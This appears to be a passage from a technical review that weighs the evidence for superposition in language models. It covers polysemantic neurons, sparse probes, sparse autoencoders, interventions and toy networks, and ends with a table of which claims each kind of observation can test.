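Polysemantic neurons are the oldest evidence for superposition and still the easiest to find. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. But rotation can produce such neurons without superposition, and so can the ordinary training objective of a language model. Bricken and colleagues discovered the second cause when they tried to prevent superposition.

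"Towards Monosemanticity" reports training models to activate very few neurons at a time, in the extreme case only one. This removed superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. The paper explains this with an example of a single neuron that is either on or off and four equally common inputs, A, B, C and D. The inputs never occur together, and each has its own correct next token.

- If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty and otherwise has to guess among three. Its average loss is (3/4) × ln 3, or about 0.82.
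- If the neuron is on for A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens. Its average loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two unrelated inputs, A and B. Because its output is the same for both, the neuron represents one property, "A or B", in one dimension, so it isn't in superposition under the counting definition.

Bricken and colleagues note that the two options in this example may perform equally well under a squared-error loss, but the example uses the loss that language models are trained on. We should therefore expect a language model to have neurons with several unrelated meanings, with or without superposition.

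### Detecting "social security"

Gurnee and colleagues looked for features that several polysemantic neurons represent together, which would be a more specific sign of superposition. They used sparse probes to study seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A sparse probe is a linear classifier that uses at most *k* neurons, so a probe with *k* = 1 picks out the most informative neuron.

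One set of experiments concerned 21 compound words, such as "social security", "prime factors" and "blood pressure". These suit the purpose because the model receives the two words as separate tokens, but together they mean something that neither means alone. Common word sequences are also extremely numerous, so a layer would have good reason to pack them tightly. For each compound, the researchers collected short texts of 24 tokens:

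- 2,000 that end in the compound
- 4,000 that end in its first word followed by a different second word
- 4,000 that end in its second word preceded by a different first word.

The probe read the MLP neurons at the last token. A neuron that merely detects "security" would fail this test, because it would also respond to phrases such as "national security".

For each compound, many single neurons passed the test almost perfectly. But on a much wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated word sequences. One neuron in the smallest model responded to "prime factors" and also to "International Coven", the beginning of "International Covenant". In a search of 10 billion tokens for the inputs that activated this neuron most, 16 of the top 20 were German words beginning with "Schönhe", so someone who looked only at the strongest examples would have missed the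 other sequences it responds to.

The main result is three neurons in the same layer that each respond to "social security" and mostly stay inactive when only one of the two words is present. Each also responds to other sequences, some more strongly than to "social security". The sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination the researchers observed.

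Adding works because the neurons differ in which other word pairs they respond to. If each neuron responded to an independent 2% of other word pairs, only about 0.0008% of those pairs would activate all three. The universal AND construction of Hänni and colleagues works on the same principle, but these neurons come from a trained language model.

### Did the experiment show more features than neurons?

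Gurnee and colleagues believe that they found the first example of superposition among the neurons of a real language model. But they also write that superposition is a global phenomenon, and that showing it conclusively requires identifying more features than neurons. They don't report identifying that many. Their experiment covered 21 compounds, and the 1-billion-parameter model has 8,192 neurons in each MLP.

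Instead, they call it "evidently true" that there are more features than neurons, because text contains so many rare facts, names and phrases. For example, GPT-3 has about 5 million neurons, and they think it has probably learned about more people than that. This argument concerns the whole network, since it counts the neurons in every layer. It is plausible, but it assumes that each person is a separate feature. If the model represents a person as a combination of properties, such as an occupation, a nationality and a period, it could distinguish millions of people with far fewer features, just as eight neurons can represent 16 coloured shapes.

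The same difficulty affects sparse probes. If one neuron predicts a property badly and three predict it well, the three may share it in superposition, or each may represent a simpler property. For example, Gurnee and colleagues note that a model could identify living female soccer players with one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for soccer. The second explanation fits "social security" less well, because the neurons involved have so many unrelated meanings.

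They also tested whether the neurons' axes matter. In each layer, they compared the 50 most informative neurons with the 50 most informative random combinations of neurons. The neurons predicted the compounds better. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the rotation argument, because there should be no such difference if features lay at arbitrary angles to the neurons.

Their evidence from the weights is weaker. Neurons in roughly the first quarter of the layers tend to have large input weights and large negative biases, as predicted by their model of detecting word sequences in superposition. But a layer with a separate neuron for each sequence would also need negative biases, to keep each neuron off when only one of its words is present.

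The experiment supports one part of the computational claim, that neurons in a language model jointly detect a combination of words while also responding to many others. It doesn't show how many features there are in total. It also can't test cross-layer superposition, because each probe reads only one layer. Gurnee and colleagues think that models almost certainly use superposition across layers, but they leave this for later work.

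### Dictionary size and the number of features

Sparse autoencoders seem better suited to counting features, because they produce thousands or millions of candidates at once. Bricken and colleagues trained several on the activations of the 512 neurons in their model's MLP, and mostly analyzed one with 4,096 latents. The smallest had 512 latents and the largest had 131,072, or 256 for each neuron.

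The researchers made the dictionaries larger than the layer because they already believed the layer was in superposition, so none of these numbers is a finding about the model. They take no firm position on whether networks are really made of features or whether features are just a convenient description, but they think that finding similar features in different models suggests features are more than an accident of one model.

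Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on the same site in Claude 3 Sonnet, and their results show that the total depends on the researcher's choice. A latent counts as live here if it was active at least once in ten million tokens.

| Latents chosen by the researchers | Never active in the sample | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
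| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 12 million |

The model didn't change between rows, yet the number of live latents grew more than tenfold. Part of this growth comes from dividing concepts more finely. One "San Francisco" latent in the smallest dictionary corresponds to two in the middle one and 11 in the largest. We can't tell from the dictionary whether those 11 latents are separate features in the model or regions of one feature.

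The larger dictionaries also cover concepts that the smaller ones lack, but even the largest has gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet can name all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them. They take this as a sign that the model has many more features than they found. However, a missing latent doesn't prove that the dictionary missed a feature, because, as they point out, a model can specify a concept through several broader features. New York City, for instance, could be "large non-capital city" together with "in New York state".

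The more common a concept is, the more likely it is to have its own latent. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, the chance that a dictionary included a concept passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. By this rule, finding a latent for something that occurs once in a billion tokens would take about a billion live latents. The number of latents found could keep rising as long as researchers train larger dictionaries on more data.

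These results better support the counting definition if we assume only that a small fraction of the live latents are features of the model. Superposition at one site requires only more features than dimensions. If just 1% of the 12 million live latents were separate features, there would be about 120,000, more than any plausible width. The argument still requires an independent check of that 1% figure, which the usual scores don't provide.

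### Good reconstruction from the wrong directions

The autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, with fewer than 300 latents active on an average token. Explained variance measures how well the autoencoders rebuild the activation vector. The recovery condition of Prieto and colleagues concerns how well a decoder estimates each feature's strength, and nobody knows those strengths in Claude 3 Sonnet.

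Two sets of latents can reconstruct the same activations equally well but differ in total strength. Olah's eight-neuron code has one neuron for each of four colours and four shapes. An autoencoder could learn eight latents, one for each colour and shape, or 16 latents, one for each combination. Both sets rebuild every activation vector exactly. The first represents a red circle with two latents at strength 1, for a total of 2. The second uses one latent, pointing halfway between "red" and "circle", at strength √2, or about 1.41.

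Training penalises the total strength of the active latents, so the autoencoder tends to learn the 16 colour-shape combinations if its dictionary is large enough. It then explains all the variance, but none of its latents matches any of the eight colour and shape directions. A researcher who treated latents as features would count 16 features in eight dimensions and report superposition, even though every colour and shape has its own neuron in the layer.

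Random directions can explain a lot of variance if there are enough of them. Suppose a site has width 4,096 and we generate 12 million random directions. For any activation vector, we pick the 300 directions closest to it, add them up and scale the result. By a rough calculation, this accounts for about 57% of the vector's squared length, although the directions have nothing to do with the model. At a width of 8,192, it would be about 40%. Anthropic hasn't disclosed the width of Claude 3 Sonnet, so we can't compare these numbers directly with the 65%, but explained variance of this size can arise without finding the right directions.

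Shi and colleagues cite an experimental control of this kind by Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who trained sparse autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting points. These scored close to fully trained autoencoders on several standard evaluations. Such evaluations measure, for example, how well a description in words predicts when a latent is active, or how the output changes when someone edits the activations along the latent's direction.

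This control shows that a good score on those evaluations isn't enough to tell learned directions from nearly random ones, a distinction the claim of identification requires. It doesn't show that fully trained dictionaries contain no true features. Hänni and colleagues had already written in 2024 that it was unclear how far the success of dictionaries supports the superposition hypothesis.

A test with known features, such as the merged words of Arora and colleagues, avoids the problem because its results can be checked against the correct answers. That test gave good evidence for superposition as addition. The theory is less encouraging for sparse autoencoders. Shi and colleagues report an analysis by Cui and colleagues (2025) in which the best possible autoencoder recovers the true features only under strict sparsity conditions. That result holds for particular mathematical models of the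 data, and we don't know how closely language models resemble them.

Comparing latents with neurons doesn't supply the missing check either. Templeton and colleagues found that 82% of the latents they sampled from their smallest dictionary had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in any earlier layer. Randomly chosen latents were also easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons. Both results show that the dictionary offers something single neurons don't, but a rotated set of features, with no more features than dimensions, could produce them too.

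### Changing a feature's value

Interventions are the best evidence that a model uses the concept a latent seems to represent. One latent in Claude 3 Sonnet is active on many kinds of programming error, including division by zero and misspelled variable names in three programming languages, but not on spelling mistakes in ordinary English. When Templeton and colleagues gave the model correct code and set the latent to three times its maximum, the model produced an error message. When they gave it faulty code and set the latent to minus five times its maximum, the model produced the output that the corrected code would have produced.

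Another latent is active on functions that add numbers. The researchers showed the model a function that multiplies two numbers and asked what it would return for 1 and 2. The model normally answered 2. When they set the addition latent to five times its maximum activation, the model answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum.

These effects are specific and would be hard to explain if the directions were unrelated to errors or addition. However, the values are far outside their natural range. Such a large change also alters the reading of every feature whose direction overlaps with the latent's, so it is hard to tell which alteration produced the effect.

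Removing a latent is a less drastic test. In one example, the model had to output a word for how John feels after he says he wants to be alone. The two latents whose removal most reduced the model's preference for "sad" over "happy" were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. This supports the claim that the model uses both latents on this input.

Neither kind of test gives evidence about how many features there are, because a network with one neuron for each feature would pass both. Gurnee and colleagues found that switching off a single neuron for French raised the smallest Pythia model's loss on French text by 8% on average. That neuron appears to have only one meaning, so the effect is causal evidence for a feature that may not be in superposition. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, switching off one French neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%.

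A failed intervention is also hard to interpret. When Gurnee and colleagues switched off single neurons that predict a person's gender or occupation, the model's answers changed very little. They suggest that other neurons may duplicate the information, or that an earlier layer had already computed it and these neurons only respond to the result.

### Readable ANDs in a random layer

Another problem with using probes as evidence for computation in superposition is that an untrained layer can pass the test. Hänni and colleagues prove that every AND is readable in random layers with normally distributed weights and no biases, assuming that few features are present at once.

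You can read "A and B" by sorting the neurons into those whose weights from A and B have the same sign and those whose weights have opposite signs. The reading is the first group's average output minus the second's, scaled so that the correct value is 1. With weights of standard deviation 1, the average outputs after the ReLU are as follows.

| Features present | Same-sign group | Opposite-sign group | Difference |
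|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

If only A is present, its weights have the same distribution in both groups, so the two averages cancel when subtracted. If B is present too, the two weights reinforce each other in one group and partly cancel in the other. Dividing the difference between the averages by 0.47 gives A AND B. With 2,000 neurons and only A present, the typical error is about 0.06, and it shrinks as the layer gets wider.

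The same neurons give a separate reading for every other pair. If computational superposition only required a layer to have more readable new features than neurons, this random layer would have it, even though the layer is untrained and nothing uses its results. The definition therefore also has to require that the network uses the features it computes.

Hänni and colleagues' proof may also explain why Marks (2024) found that linear probes on language models could read the XOR of arbitrary pairs of features. The XOR is true when exactly one of the two features is present, and no linear probe can compute it from those two features alone. But it equals A + B minus twice the AND, where A and B are 1 if the corresponding feature is present and 0 if not, so a layer that happens to make ANDs readable also makes XORs readable. The researchers also advise caution about sparse autoencoders, because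 the model may not use all the features that the autoencoders' latents represent.

This is a reason for caution about the three "social security" neurons, but it doesn't fully explain them. A random layer spreads each AND thinly over all its neurons, whereas Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons that were nearly perfect on their test set, so training has clearly shaped these neurons. The ablations described above concern other neurons, so the three-neuron result shows that the feature can be read from these neurons, not that the network uses it.

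### Trained networks with a known task

The best evidence for computational superposition comes from small networks whose task is known. In one experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute value of each of its inputs. Computing one absolute value exactly takes two ReLU neurons, one for positive values and one for negative ones. The network had fewer neurons than inputs. When the inputs were sparse, it learned to share neurons among the inputs.

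The researchers then traced how the network controlled the interference. Where one neuron wrongly raised an unrelated output, another pushed that output down, and the ReLU at the output set the negative result to zero. This tracing shows what particular neurons do, which a low loss alone cannot show. The interventions on the 50-neuron network trained on the fourth power of the error give similar support.

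Shi and colleagues also report that Adler and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on logical formulas made of ANDs and found recurring patterns in the signs of the learned weights, which show how the network routes inputs to outputs. In each case, the researchers knew the target functions before they looked for sharing, so they did not have to infer the features from the activations. The evidence from language models is weakest at that step.

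Hänni and colleagues mention one indirect sign that language models compute in superposition over several layers. Such a computation has to remove small errors before they build up, and Heimersheim and Mendel (2023) found that small changes to an activation vector hardly affect GPT-2 small's output. Hänni and colleagues call this weak evidence for error correction. A network's output might also be stable for reasons unrelated to superposition, such as tolerance of ordinary variation in its inputs.

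### Adversarial examples as indirect evidence

An adversarial example is an input with small, deliberate changes that make a network give a wrong answer. Shi and colleagues list vulnerability to such inputs among the phenomena researchers have tried to explain by superposition, citing Elhage and colleagues, Gorton and Lewis (2025), and Stevinson and colleagues (2026).

Suppose 10,000 features have random directions in 512 dimensions, and a later layer reads one of them along its own direction. Each of the other features interferes with the reading, adding or subtracting only about 4% of its strength. But someone who knows the directions can raise the reading by slightly increasing or decreasing thousands of features at once. If the vector of changes has length 0.1, the reading can move by about 0.45, compared with at most 0.1 if the directions were orthogonal.

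At most, this supports the claim that feature directions overlap. It doesn't measure how many features there are or whether a decoder can recover them on ordinary inputs. Even the claim about overlap requires ruling out other causes. For example, a classifier that adds up small contributions from 10,000 separate inputs is open to the same attack, even if every input has its own dimension. Attackers also change features only indirectly, through pixels or words, so they may not be able to make the changes this calculation assumes.

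### What each observation can test

There is less evidence for cross-layer and whole-network claims, and simpler explanations fit much of it. A crosscoder latent can write to many layers because a feature persists across them. The components that Bushnaq and colleagues found in a model's weights reproduce its behaviour only approximately. The table shows what evidence each kind of observation can provide for the five claims.

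| Observation | Counting: more features than dimensions at one site | Overlap and recovery | Computational: more computed features than neurons | Cross-layer: several layers form one feature | Whole network: a larger network simulated by a smaller one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polysemantic neurons | Weak, since rotation and the training loss also produce them | No test of recovery | Weak, for the same reasons | No test | No test |
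| Successful probes | Relevant only with more than *m* separate features | Support recovery of the probed features, but not overlap | Weak alone, since a random layer can pass | No test when the probe reads one layer | No test |
| Large dictionaries | Suggestive, but the researcher chooses the size | The size forces overlap, and nobody can check recovery without known features | No test | No test when trained on one site | No test |
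| Interventions | Show that a feature matters, but give no total | No test of accuracy | Strong in toy networks, where they confirm how neurons are shared | Can separate joint formation from amplification | Can test a proposed part, but not the whole |
| Multi-layer latents | No test | No test | No test | Weak, since persistence also produces them | Help to count each feature once, but give no reliable total |
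| Weight components | No direct test | No direct test | Relevant if a layer uses more components than neurons | Possible after grouping components from several layers | Most direct, but the decompositions are still approximate |
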